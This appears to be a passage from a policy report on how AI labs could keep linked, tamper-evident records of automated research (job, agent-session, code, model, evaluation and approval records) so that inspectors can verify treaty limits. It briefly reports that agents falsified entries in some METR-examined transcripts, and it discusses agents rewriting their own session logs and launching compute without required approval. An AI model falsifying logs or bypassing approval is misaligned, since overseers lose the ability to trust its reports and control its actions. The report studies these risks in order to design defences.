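No law in force in early December 2026 appears to require a lab to keep raw logs of its internal research. Existing duties begin with other events, such as the sale of a high-risk system, the release of a model, an incident or the redaction of a document, so the agent's 2:10 a.m. experiment doesn't appear to trigger them.

The EU's logging rule would not cover the experiment even after December 2027, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Lawmakers wrote this exemption to avoid burdening researchers, but a limit on automated research would have to cover that work.

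If the agent had broken out of its test environment and caused serious harm, the lab would have to report the incident in California and, if it follows the EU code, keep what it gathered about the incident for at least five years. But the duty to gather information would probably start too late to preserve logs that the lab had deleted in the weeks before anyone noticed the incident.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's criminal ban on destroying records would not fill the gap either, because it does not cover routine deletion by someone with no investigation in mind.

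ARI described the gap similarly in August, after all three states had passed their laws. It wrote that evidence of how far AI research is automating itself remains in internal systems, which companies have an incentive to keep private. ARI proposes a new reporting system, but a government could begin with a shorter rule that requires each lab to keep the job ledgers and agent transcripts it already produces until lawmakers decide who may see them.

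## What should each record contain, and in what common format?

Inspectors need records that follow a single schema to compare labs or to check one lab against a treaty limit. If labs only had to keep their existing job ledgers and agent transcripts, they would preserve evidence, but each lab would use its own field names and omit whatever its engineers didn't need. The schema's fields can come from the questions inspectors would ask about any experiment: what ran, on which chips, who or what started it and why, what resulted, and which person reviewed it.

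### Six linked records

| Record | When the lab's software writes it | Questions it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing job | Someone or something requests chips | What ran, on which chips, for how long and why? |
| Agent session | An AI agent starts work | Which model did the work, and on whose instructions? |
| Code change | New code enters the lab's code store | Who or what wrote the code? |
| Model version | A job saves a model for later use | What did the lab make this model from? |
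| Evaluation | The lab tests a model | What did the experiment find? |
| Human approval | A person accepts or refuses something | Who decided, when, and about what? |

One agent session may launch 50 jobs, and one job may run code written by a dozen people and agents, so a single file per experiment would either repeat or omit a lot of information. Six short records avoid this because each has its own identifier that the others can cite.

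All six would begin with the same header, containing the identifier, the schema version, the time of writing and the software that wrote the record. To correct an entry, the lab would write a new record that includes the old one's identifier, much as states do under Code 10.

The launch field needs at least three permitted values: "person", "AI agent" and "scheduled program". Without the third, a lab would have to log a nightly test started by a script as if a person or an AI agent had started it.

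The purpose field could use the categories in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which divides a lab's computing into three successive stages of training, plus evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for the lab's own staff and agents) and external deployment. The paper says labs probably already track their computing closely to control costs, so the main difficulty is sorting jobs into categories. It suggests a classifier, a program that tags each job as it reaches the cluster. Because a classifier makes mistakes, its tag should go in a separate field from the purpose the lab declared. Inspectors could start with the jobs where the two differ.

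Each record should give the identifier of the model's *parent*, the model whose weights the training started from. Documentation often covers only the latest step, so a reader needs this identifier to find the rest. Under the European Commission's transparency chapter, for example, a company that modifies someone else's model has to document only the modification. The record should also list any model whose outputs were used as training data, since training on outputs can pass on abilities without copying weights.

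Inspectors may also want to group records by project. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines a *contribution* as a unit of research work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. A contribution number on every record would let inspectors find all the records for a contribution and the person or team accountable for it.

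### The 2:10 a.m. experiment in full

The tables below give the minimum fields for each record, with invented entries for the overnight experiment. The researcher is R-118, the experiment runs on 12 March 2027, and all times are in UTC.

**Computing job JOB-50881**

| Field | Entry | What an inspector can test |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, started, ended | 02:10:04, 02:10:31, 08:10:31 | Do the power readings rise and fall at these times? |
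| Chips | 512 serial numbers | Are they all in the chip registry, and did another job claim any of them for the same hours? |
| Chip-hours | 3,072 | Does this equal 512 chips × 6 hours? |
| Launched by | AI agent, SES-7714 | Does the session's transcript contain this launch? |
| Code, data, settings | CHG-9350, with file locations and random seed | Does a re-run give the same result? |
| Purpose | Experiment | Does the code fit this purpose? |
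| Approved before launch | Nobody | Did the rules require a person's approval? |
| Outcome | Completed, saved MOD-2207 | Does the saved model exist? |

**Agent session SES-7714**

| Field | Entry | What an inspector can test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | MOD-0041 | How soon after creating this model did the lab use it for research? |
| Started by | R-118, 18:00 on 11 March | Does she remember setting the task? |
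| Instruction | Make the small model learn faster | Did the agent stay within its task? |
| Account | R-118's own | Which other jobs under this account does the lab attribute to her? |
| Permissions | List of agent permissions, version 12 | Did the list let an agent use 512 chips without asking? |
| Messages from people after the start | 0 | Did anyone direct the agent while it worked? |
| End and transcript | 08:31, with file location | Does the transcript cover the whole session? |

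**Code change CHG-9350**

| Field | Entry | What an inspector can test |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | AI agent, SES-7714 | Does the transcript show the agent writing this code? |
| Entered code store | 02:08 | Did the code exist before the job that used it? |
| Previous version | CHG-9342 | Which lines did the agent change? |
| Reason | Faster learning from the same data | Does the change plausibly do this? |

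**Model version MOD-2207**

| Field | Entry | What an inspector can test |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | None | Could 3,072 chip-hours have trained this model from nothing? |
| Models that supplied training data | None | Does the data contain text that another model wrote? |
| Produced by | JOB-50881 | Does the job record list this model as its output? |
| Hash of the weights | A short code calculated from the file | Is the file on disk the model that the job saved? |
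| Permitted use | Research only | Has the lab used the model for anything else? |

**Evaluation EVAL-3120**

| Field | Entry | What an inspector can test |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | MOD-2207 and MOD-2206 | Did the lab train both with the same amount of computing? |
| Test | Internal language test, version 4 | Did both models take the same version? |
| Run in | JOB-50902 | Does the ledger include the chip-hours of the test? |
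| Scores | 63.4 and 61.0 | Does repeating the test give similar scores? |
| Conclusion | Keep the change | Do later training runs use CHG-9350? |
| Written by | AI agent, SES-7714 | Did the agent judge its own work? |

**Human approval APR-1188**

| Field | Entry | What an inspector can test |
|---|---|---|
| Person | R-118 | Did she have the authority to approve this? |
| Subject | CHG-9350 and EVAL-3120 | Does one approval cover one change or a thousand? |
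| Requested, opened, decided | 08:31, 09:01, 09:05 | Did the decision come before or after the launch? |
| Decision | Accepted | How often does she refuse? |
| Help from AI | Read the agent's summary | Did she rely on the agent's own account of its work? |

An inspector can start from any of these records. The identifiers in the model's record lead back to the job, the agent session and the researcher. A search from the session record finds every other job the agent launched that night. The approval came six hours and 55 minutes after the launch, although a rule required it in advance.

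The session's model field would help show whether a lab had followed a rule that Bodkin and colleagues attribute to Lifland and colleagues, which requires labs to wait before using a new model for AI research. If the lab had created MOD-0041 on 20 January, it would have waited 50 days before using it in this session.

Links between records also make a careless deletion visible. If the lab erased the session record, the records of the job, the code change and the evaluation would still refer to SES-7714. The lab would have to alter all three to pass the experiment off as the researcher's own, and explain why she was working at 2:10 a.m. But a lab that controls every system could make those changes consistently.

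### Computing the share of automated research

ARI proposes that labs report the share of their computing that goes to autonomous work, which requires a definition of "autonomous". In the month when the example lab used 8.4 million chip-hours for experiments, agents launched 75% of that work. If agents also wrote the code for 90% of it, and 50% ran without a person's advance approval, the lab could defend reporting any of the three percentages, and a lab that wanted to look cautious would report the lowest. Inspectors with the linked records could calculate all three. Regulators could also change the definition later and recalculate earlier months, which would be impossible if the lab had kept only its reported percentage.

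Automated research uses computing for inference as well as experiments, because agents run a model to plan and write code. Chan and colleagues treat a shift towards internal inference as a possible sign of automation. Suppose that four million of the 40 million chip-hours the lab logged as answering users' requests had gone to its own research agents. Automated research would then have used 10.3 million chip-hours instead of 6.3 million, exceeding a limit of 8.4 million that the lab had appeared to meet. The schema therefore needs separate values for internal and external inference, and a treaty has to specify whether internal inference counts towards the limit.

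The share of AI output that people examine, ARI's other auditable figure, depends just as much on definitions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives data on how the company supervises its agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reached a person.

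Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 were flagged. If both reports describe the same flags, the agents produced between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and this system sent about one in every one to two million to a person. People must have examined a larger share of the work than that, because staff also read what their own agents produce. Still, a lab could use the same logs to report truthfully either that it monitors all agent activity or that people read almost none of it. The schema would therefore have to define a unit of output and distinguish review by a person, by a person with AI help, and by AI alone.

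Counting reviews cannot show whether the reviewers understood the work. R-118, for example, spent only four minutes on her review. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. The rates were far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select a contribution and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI assistance. After a failed audit, work on that contribution would stop until the team could show that it understood the work. Linked records would help auditors pick a contribution and find the right people, but the auditors would have to judge the explanations themselves.

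### What labs and researchers can only estimate

Anthropic's September post also introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (AI has no part in a task) to AL5 (AI works with no person involved). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Mint reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages.

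The 2:10 a.m. experiment shows why such a rating is an estimate. R-118 set a general goal and accepted the result, which fits AL4. But AL4 also requires a person to supervise and correct the agent as it works, and she was asleep. A strict rater might decide that the experiment fits no level exactly. Business Today reports Anthropic's caveats that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Another group could repeat the rating using the session's instruction, its count of human messages and its approval record, which don't depend on what people happened to write in Slack.

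A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog objects to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, because having AI changes which work a company takes on. Suppose researchers ran 100 experiments both last year and this year, while AI agents ran none last year and 900 small ones this year. AI's share of experiments would rise from zero to 90%, even though the researchers did as much as before. Reporting chip-hours as well as the number of experiments would show how small the agents' experiments were, but not how much they mattered, such as whether any led to a discovery.

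The share of code written by AI has a similar weakness. A lab can calculate it exactly if every code change has an author field, but a thousand routine lines count for more than one line that changes how a model learns. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on Anthropic's output as Claude writes more.

The quantity that worries governments most is how much AI speeds up research, and no log contains it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure it. Its evidence included benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

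METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Evaluation and model records in a common format would give other groups the dated scores they need to check the size of the increase. Checking how much of it came from AI requires a guess about how fast the lab would have moved without AI.

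Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up competitors. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A schema could reduce this problem by storing basic facts about a job separately from the lab's technical ideas. The chips, times, launch field and approval time of JOB-50881 reveal little about the lab's methods, so inspectors could take them off site while the code and the agent's reasoning stayed in the building.

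| Measure | Proposed or reported by | Computed or estimated? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing used for autonomous work | ARI | Computed from job, session and approval records, once regulators define "autonomous" |
| Computing by type of use | Chan and colleagues, Anthropic | Computed from declared purposes, estimated if a classifier assigns them |
| Share of AI output that people examined | ARI | Computed from approval records, but without the depth of review |
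| Share of code that AI wrote | Anthropic | Computed from the author field of code changes |
| Actions agents may take without approval | Chan and colleagues | Read from the permission list, then compared with session records |
| Defects in AI output, by level of review | Chan and colleagues | Partly computed, because nobody can count defects that nobody has found |
| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic | Estimated from ratings of work records |
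| Increase in the speed of research | METR | Estimated from test scores and interviews |

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including staff surveys, how researchers use their time and computing's share of research spending. They warn that most of these lag behind events and that labs might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Bodkin and colleagues add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which has published similar figures, has proposed a threshold at which any of these figures would trigger a limit. The computed measures are a safer basis for a treaty limit, because a lab and an inspector using the same records will get the same number.

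### Existing formats

No existing standard covers all six records, but several cover parts of them.

The EU AI Act's logging rule for high-risk systems prescribes no format. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by a developer of log-signing software, identifies two draft standards that could supply one, both unfinished in April 2026. ISO/IEC DIS 24970 is an international draft on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one on logging and human oversight. If the EU formally recognises the finished European standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so many will probably adopt it. But a standard for monitoring systems that customers use is unlikely to cover which earlier model a model was built from or which chips ran an experiment.

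OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for reporting what it does. A *trace* follows one task through a system as a series of steps, recording each step's identifier, its start and end times, and the identifier of the step that caused it. The project's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model, the number of tokens (pieces of text) it read and wrote, and the tools an agent called. The format suits agent sessions well and would have supplied the times of individual actions, which were missing from the OpenAI transcripts METR studied.

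Two OpenTelemetry features designed for ordinary monitoring would have to change for inspections. The AI conventions recommend leaving out the text of instructions and replies by default, and operators can choose to keep only a sample of traces. OpenTelemetry also has no standard fields for a model's parent, the purpose of an experiment or a person's approval of a research result. In 2025 the project renamed the field for the model's provider and still marked the AI conventions as under development.

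The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published its provenance model, PROV, in 2013. PROV describes how things came to exist, using *entities* such as files, *activities* that use or produce them, and *agents* (people, organisations or programs) that bear responsibility. In the example, the model and the code are entities, the job is an activity, and R-118 and the AI system are both agents. PROV can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another, as the AI system did for R-118 overnight.

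PROV is general enough to express every link in the sample records. For the same reason, it has no standard terms for chips, chip-hours or approvals and leaves the choice of details to its users, so two labs could follow it and still produce records that nobody could compare.

| Format | Status | Most useful for | Main gaps for research records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft, unfinished in April 2026 | Events in AI systems in use | Probably chips, model parents and the purpose of experiments |
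| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, unfinished in April 2026 | Logging and human oversight of high-risk systems | Probably the same |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | In use, still under development in 2025 | Steps within an agent session | Model parents, purpose, approvals, complete text by default |
| W3C PROV | Finished in 2013 | Links between records | Required fields and terms for computing |

A treaty schema could take the links from PROV and the steps of agent sessions from OpenTelemetry, and add its own fields for jobs, evaluations and approvals. Labs that already use OpenTelemetry would have less software to write.

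### Fixed core, flexible edges

If every lab had to use the same fixed list of fields, inspectors could add up figures from several labs and compare one year with another. Chan and colleagues warn that totals across companies could mislead if each lab defined its categories differently. But a fixed list goes out of date quickly. A list designed before labs used agents for research would probably not have included the number of messages people sent during a session.

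Bodkin and colleagues point out that in 2026 American bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing the risks of models because the technology was "novel and rapidly evolving". Waiting for the technology to settle would do more harm with a research limit, because nobody can recreate a missing year of logs to set the baseline.

A better compromise is a small core of fields that every lab must record, plus optional ones. The core would include times, chips, who or what launched the job, the code, the model's parent, the result and the reviewer, which matter however labs do research. Lists of purposes, agent permissions and test names would change more often. PROV has lasted since 2013 largely because it defines little, while OpenTelemetry's more detailed AI conventions have already changed.

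Every record needs a schema version number because even a sensible change of format can make counts over time misleading. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, labelled almost none of its code changes before February 2026, according to Amplifying (2026), a research group that counts the marks coding agents leave. In the spring Cursor labelled about a million a month in one format, and by August it was labelling 250,000 to 350,000 a week, or 1.1 to 1.5 million a month, in another. Labelled use had probably risen, but someone who searched only for the first format would have concluded that it had collapsed.

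Minor versions, such as 1.3 after 1.2, could add optional fields that older software can ignore. Changing a field's meaning would require a new major version and a table for converting old entries. For example, version 2.0 might split the launch value "AI agent" into agents started by a person and agents started by another agent. If the old records did not show which was which, the conversion should enter "unknown" instead of a guess. For a few months, labs would write records in both versions, and inspectors could check that the totals matched.

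### Testing the records

A program can run the simplest conformance tests, which check whether records follow the schema. It would check that required fields have permitted values, jobs end after they start, chip-hours equal the number of chips multiplied by hours of use, and every identifier refers to an existing record. A lab could run these checks each night and correct errors while its staff still remember the work.

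A record can pass all of these checks and still be false, so inspectors also need tests where they already know what the record should show. They could watch an agent launch a small job under a researcher's account and then read the record. If the launch field showed "person", the lab's logging would have failed. Other useful tests would cover an agent started by another agent, a job cancelled in the queue, a job that crashes, and a nightly script with no AI involved. Labs should repeat the tests whenever they change their scheduler or agent platform, because a software update can break the logging without anyone noticing.

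### Annexes for individual labs

Each lab would also need an annex, similar to a nuclear plant's facility attachment, that applies the schema to its own systems. The annex would list the software that writes each type of record, explain internal project and account names, and define any optional fields. The lab would agree the annex with the inspectorate and give notice before changing any system the annex covers.

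The annex would also settle where one record ends and the next begins. If an agent worked for three weeks and replaced its working notes with a summary every hour, one lab could log a single session and another could log 504, one for each hour. A sensible rule would start a new session whenever the model, the instruction or the responsible person changed. Labs will still differ in borderline cases, so a treaty shouldn't limit the number of sessions. Chip-hours avoid this problem because the total is the same however a lab divides the work, as long as no annex can redefine a core field.

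## How can stored records be protected from alteration?

A schema determines what the scheduler writes in the record of the overnight experiment, JOB-50881, but someone could still open the database in April and change "launched by" from "AI agent" to "person". The lab owns the database, and no outside party holds a copy that would contradict the new entry.

Protection against such an edit can have three aims, and most tools serve only one or two of them.

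| Aim | Typical tool | What happens to the April edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent change | Write-once storage | The storage system refuses it |
| Reveal change | Audit trail, or a hash that an outsider holds | The edit goes through, but inspectors can tell that the record changed |
| Prove that a record existed at a given time | Trusted timestamp | The lab can't show that the edited version existed in March |

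### Write-once storage

Rule 17a-4(f), the part of the US record-keeping rule for brokers that covers electronic storage, dates from 1997. For its first 25 years, it allowed electronic records only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* compares this with burning songs onto a CD, after which the playlist could not be changed.

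Write-once storage no longer requires discs. The SEC accepted a combination of hardware and software in 2003, and software alone in 2019. In a typical system of this kind, each record has an expiry date, and the software blocks every command to change or delete it before then.

Brokers disliked the requirement because they couldn't run their business on such storage. Their working systems change with every trade, so they copied the records into a second system used only for compliance. The SEC's release on the amended rule (2022) described these copies as static snapshots that were harder to reach than the working records. The brokerage LPL Financial told the SEC that its write-once system was expensive to build and maintain. Another broker, Fidelity, said the copies were hard to search, so examiners usually asked for extracts from the original systems.

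The SEC agreed that its staff rarely asked for the write-once copies, except when they suspected that someone had altered a record. Under a limit on automated research, suspected tampering is the main reason to have inspectors, so the brokers' complaint carries less weight for a lab. But an archive that nobody reads can be faulty for years, so inspectors could compare a sample of it with the working records on every visit, even when they suspect nothing.

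### The audit trail

Since 2023, brokers have had a choice. They can keep using write-once storage, or they can keep records in their ordinary business systems if those systems maintain an audit trail, a time-stamped history from which the firm can rebuild the original record. A firm may also mix the two, for example by keeping emails in write-once storage and its ledgers in a system with an audit trail. The trail must contain:

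- every change to the record and every deletion of any part of it;
- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted the record;
- the identity of the individual who did it, "if applicable";
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

After the April edit, the ledger would show "person", but such a trail would keep the old value, the time of the change and the account that made it.

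The words "if applicable" came from a comment that the actor is often an automated process, not a person. That wording is reasonable for a broker's overnight software, but in a lab it would allow an AI agent to rewrite the record of its own experiment without any name appearing in the audit trail. A rule for labs should therefore require the trail to identify both the agent session and a person.

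The SEC requires the audit trail to cover only the final version of a required record. A broker's system may update the day's list of trades thousands of times, but the trail has to cover only the finished daily list. If a lab's job ledger became final at the end of each month, staff could change the entry for 12 March until the 31st without the trail recording it. It would be safer to treat each entry as final when the software writes it.

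Trade associations had asked the SEC for a looser rule, like the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's requirement that futures firms have "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because that wording describes how a firm should design its system, while the audit-trail and write-once requirements each set a result that an examiner can test. An inspector at a lab could run the same test by changing a dummy record and asking staff to produce the original.

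An audit trail seems likely to protect a lab's records less well than write-once storage, although the SEC designed it to be equally protective. The trail is stored in a system the lab runs, so an administrator with enough access could rewrite a record and its history together, and no counterparty could contradict the result. To reduce this risk, a lab could keep its working records in a system with an audit trail and copy the core fields of each record to write-once storage.

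### Backup and outside access

Under the amended rule, the storage system must automatically check that it has captured records completely and accurately. The broker also needs either a second system that meets the same requirements or another form of redundancy that gives at least as much access. The SEC does not specify a distance between the two, but it mentions natural disasters and power outages, so two servers in one building would probably not be enough.

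Brokers must be able to hand over records both in a form people can read and in one that computers can search. The SEC gives the example of a huge spreadsheet printed on paper or saved as an image, which would slow an examination down. A lab that delivered 4,000 job records as screenshots would slow an inspection in the same way.

Regulators also need access to the records if the firm stops cooperating or collapses. The senior executive who signs the promise to hand over electronic records must have access to them, directly or through a specialist on the executive's staff. The executive may appoint up to two deputies and three specialists, but remains responsible. In a lab, the equivalent would be a named person outside the research teams who could open the logs without their help.

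A broker that chooses write-once storage must also keep records of who entered each item and any change. The storage protects a record only once it arrives, so a forger could still enter a false one.

### JPMorgan's missing setting

In 2016, JPMorgan began a project to delete documents it no longer had to keep, some from the 1970s and 1980s. The deletion kept failing. While staff looked for the fault in June 2019, they ran deletion tasks on messages from early 2018, which the law required the bank's brokerage arm to keep for three years.

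They thought this was safe. According to a law firm's account on JD Supra, the company that ran the bank's archive had stated in writing that the messages carried a code protecting them from deletion. But it had not applied the code to the retail banking email domain. The tasks permanently deleted about 47 million messages from about 8,700 mailboxes. In that domain, only messages already under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve evidence for a dispute) survived.

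A team collecting documents for legal cases first noticed the gap in October. NBC Chicago, quoting the SEC's order, reports that the bank could not produce messages requested in at least 12 investigations, eight of them by the SEC, and told only one of the eight SEC teams about the loss. In June 2023 the SEC fined the brokerage arm $4 million. In its order, the SEC called the effect on the investigations "unknown – and unknowable". The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges*.

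The bank had a retention policy, a specialist archive and a written assurance, but it lost the messages because one setting was missing in one place. A lab could make the same mistake in many places, since its scheduler, code store and agent platform may each write logs to a different system, and a newly acquired team may bring its own. The lab could test each system every night by trying to delete a dummy record. If the deletion succeeded, staff would know the lock was missing and could fix it before anyone ran a real deletion task.

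JPMorgan took about four months to discover the gap. A program that compared the number of archived messages each night with the previous night's count would have flagged it the next morning.

### Hash chains

Locks and audit trails depend on the lab's own systems, but hashes let an outsider detect a change without trusting those systems or seeing the records.

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a 32-byte code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash.

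A *hash chain* links entries by including each hash in the next calculation:

1. The software hashes the entry for the launch of JOB-50881. This gives hash 1.
2. It joins hash 1 to the entry for the end of the job and hashes both together. This gives hash 2.
3. It joins hash 2 to the entry for the saved model, MOD-2207, and hashes both. This gives hash 3.

If someone later changes the launch entry, hash 1 changes, so hashes 2 and 3 change too. The lab could quickly recalculate the whole chain and present a new hash 3, so the chain alone proves little. But an outsider who already holds the old hash 3 can see that the two don't match.

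Long chains are awkward to check. To prove that the launch entry belongs to a chain of a billion entries, the lab would have to supply every later entry, or at least a hash of each one. At 32 bytes each, those hashes alone would take up 32 GB.

### Merkle trees

A *Merkle tree* makes the same proof much smaller by combining hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records, which in the overnight experiment could be the job, the agent session, the code change and the saved model.

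| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Records | JOB-50881, SES-7714, CHG-9350, MOD-2207 |
| Hash of each record | A, B, C, D |
| Hash of each pair | AB, CD |
| Top hash | ABCD |

Suppose an inspector holds only the top hash and wants to know whether the code change, CHG-9350, was in the tree. The lab hands over that record and two hashes, D and AB. The inspector then makes three calculations:

1. Hash the record, which gives C.
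2. Hash C together with D, which gives CD.
3. Hash AB together with CD, which should give the top hash.

If the result matches, the record is the one the lab hashed at the time, and the lab has not had to show the other three.

Each doubling of the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For a tree of a billion records, the proof needs 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

| Records in the tree | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
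|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1 thousand | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

Inspectors also need to know that the lab has only added to its log since their last visit. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree-structured log for cases where nobody trusts the logger. Auditors can require the logger to prove that an entry is still present and that today's log is consistent with the one they saw before. These proofs also grow by about one step each time the log doubles in size. The prototype could add more than 1,750 events a second. At the upper estimate of 100 million transcripts a week, Anthropic's agents produce about 165 a second, so speed should not be an obstacle to hashing one entry per transcript. Hashing every action would take more capacity.

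The web already uses such trees. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, published by the internet standards body IETF, describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. When a log accepts a certificate, it issues a signed timestamp. Anyone who has seen that timestamp can later request proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to provide the proof shows that the log is faulty.

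Such receipts would help in a lab whenever an outsider witnesses an event. If inspectors watched an agent launch a test job, or a cloud company started a job on rented chips, the logger would give the inspectors or the company a signed receipt. If they could not get a proof of inclusion six months later, they would know that the lab had removed the entry or never made it.

An inspector can check one record with a few hundred bytes, but adding up a month's chip-hours requires every entry in the ledger. Google expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do checks that need the whole dataset. At a lab, inspectors could do these checks on the premises.

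### Depositing a daily hash

A lab could let an inspectorate detect later changes to its records, without revealing anything about its research, by sending it a single hash each day. Just after midnight on 13 March, for example, the lab's software would build a hash tree from all the records of 12 March, with the previous day's top hash as one more entry. It would send the new top hash to the inspectorate, which would return a signed receipt. At 32 bytes each, a year's hashes would total 11,680 bytes.

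Nobody can reconstruct the records from the hash. When inspectors arrived in September and chose JOB-50881, the lab would show them the record and its proof. They would compute a hash from these and compare it with the one deposited in March. Because of the April edit, the two hashes would not match.

A proof can reveal the contents of neighbouring records, because it includes their hashes and some records are easy to guess. If an approval record had only a few possible contents, an inspector could hash each one and see which matched. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and storing the number with the record.

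Labs could begin depositing hashes of their records before governments agree on who may inspect the labs, because a hash doesn't reveal what the records contain. Two rival governments could collect hashes from their own labs and exchange them without either learning what the other's labs were doing. If they signed a treaty a year later, each could check that nobody had altered the records from that baseline year in the meantime.

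Depositing a hash does not preserve the records. If the lab erased all its records from 12 March, the inspectorate could tell from the hash that records were missing, but not what they contained. A treaty would have to count a hash without matching records as a breach, much as the IAEA's board can report a state when the agency can't verify that no material has gone missing. The lab would still need write-once storage and a backup to avoid breaching the treaty by accident.

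### Proving when a record existed

The inspectorate's receipt also serves as a timestamp, showing that the records covered by the hash existed by the time the inspectorate signed. Commercial services provide timestamps too, by signing a hash together with the current time. A lab could use two of these services in different countries so that no single one could help it cheat.

Timing matters most for approvals. R-118 approved the overnight experiment only at 09:05, after it had finished. If the lab added an approval in June and backdated it to 01:55, the record's absence from the March deposit would expose it. But if R-118 had written the backdated approval at noon on the same day, it would have entered the daily deposit, and the hashes would not expose it.

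Hourly deposits would close most of this gap, because the 02:00 deposit would not contain an approval that someone wrote at noon. The 24 daily deposits would total only 768 bytes. For approvals given just before a launch, the scheduler could refuse to start a job until it had a receipt for the approval. Hourly deposits would also commit the lab to the launch entry by 03:00, five hours before anyone knew whether the experiment had found something worth hiding.

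A timestamp shows only the latest time a record could have been written, so a lab could prepare a false record days in advance and have it stamped on the right date. To establish the earliest time too, the inspectorate could publish a new random number every hour, which the logger would copy into every record. A record that contains the 02:00 number and appears in the 03:00 deposit must have been finalized between those times.

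### Keeping the keys away from the agents

Someone has to sign the entries, and the signature protects them only while the signing key stays secret. An AI agent that could read the key could rewrite the log of its own session and sign the new version. This risk is plausible, since agents had falsified entries in some of the transcripts that METR examined.

Help Net Security's article on the EU's logging rule recommends that the software sign each agent action with a key the agent doesn't hold, link each signature to the previous one, and store the receipt where the agent can't access it. The article also notes that the EU rule does not require tamper-proof logs, even though a log that someone can alter without detection is weak evidence.

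A lab can keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs data but never releases the key. This prevents theft of the key, but the device will also sign false entries. The entries therefore have to come directly from the scheduler and the agent platform, through a channel that agents can't write to. Agents often work under researchers' accounts, so those accounts shouldn't have access to the logger either.

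If an agent or a dishonest employee takes over the logger, the entries made before the takeover can still be protected. Crosby and Wallach aim for this property, although auditors may not know when the takeover happened. With hourly deposits, an intruder who gained control at 02:40 could rewrite the log only back to 02:00. A logger can shorten this exposed period by calculating a new key from the old one every few minutes and then erasing the old one, so that an intruder never finds the keys for earlier entries.

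### Copies outside the lab's control

Hashes can show that a record is missing, but it can't be restored without a second copy. If the lab holds both copies, it can destroy both. The second copy should therefore be kept somewhere the lab can't access without someone else's cooperation, and whoever keeps it shouldn't be able to learn the lab's secrets from it.

A lab can store an encrypted copy of its records with an outside company that can't read them. But if only the lab has the key, it can refuse to decrypt the records or claim to have lost the key. The SEC's lighter undertaking for cloud companies guards against the reverse problem, where access depends on the storage company. A cloud company can't use that undertaking if the broker needs the company's help to decrypt the records.

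Splitting the archive's key would stop a lab from blocking access to the records. Under a common method, three parties each hold a share of the key, and any two can open the archive. If the lab, the inspectorate and a neutral company each held a share, the inspectorate and the company could open the archive if the lab refused, and the records would still be readable if the lab lost its share. Labs would probably resist, since the other two could also read their code and their agents' reasoning without permission. They might accept the arrangement for the core fields alone, which reveal little about their methods.

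The other option is to keep the copy in the lab under joint seal. Nuclear inspectors use seals that show whether someone has opened a container. The lab and the inspectorate could each put such a seal on a locked cabinet of write-once disks, so the secrets would never leave the building. Staff have to add new records constantly, so the cabinet would need a one-way connection that both sides had examined. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties build small computing clusters, physically secure them together, and use them to analyse evidence from data centres. A sealed archive could share the same room, cameras and guards, although Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the work that remains. The lab would also need a second sealed copy at another site in case of fire.

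### False entries and missing ones

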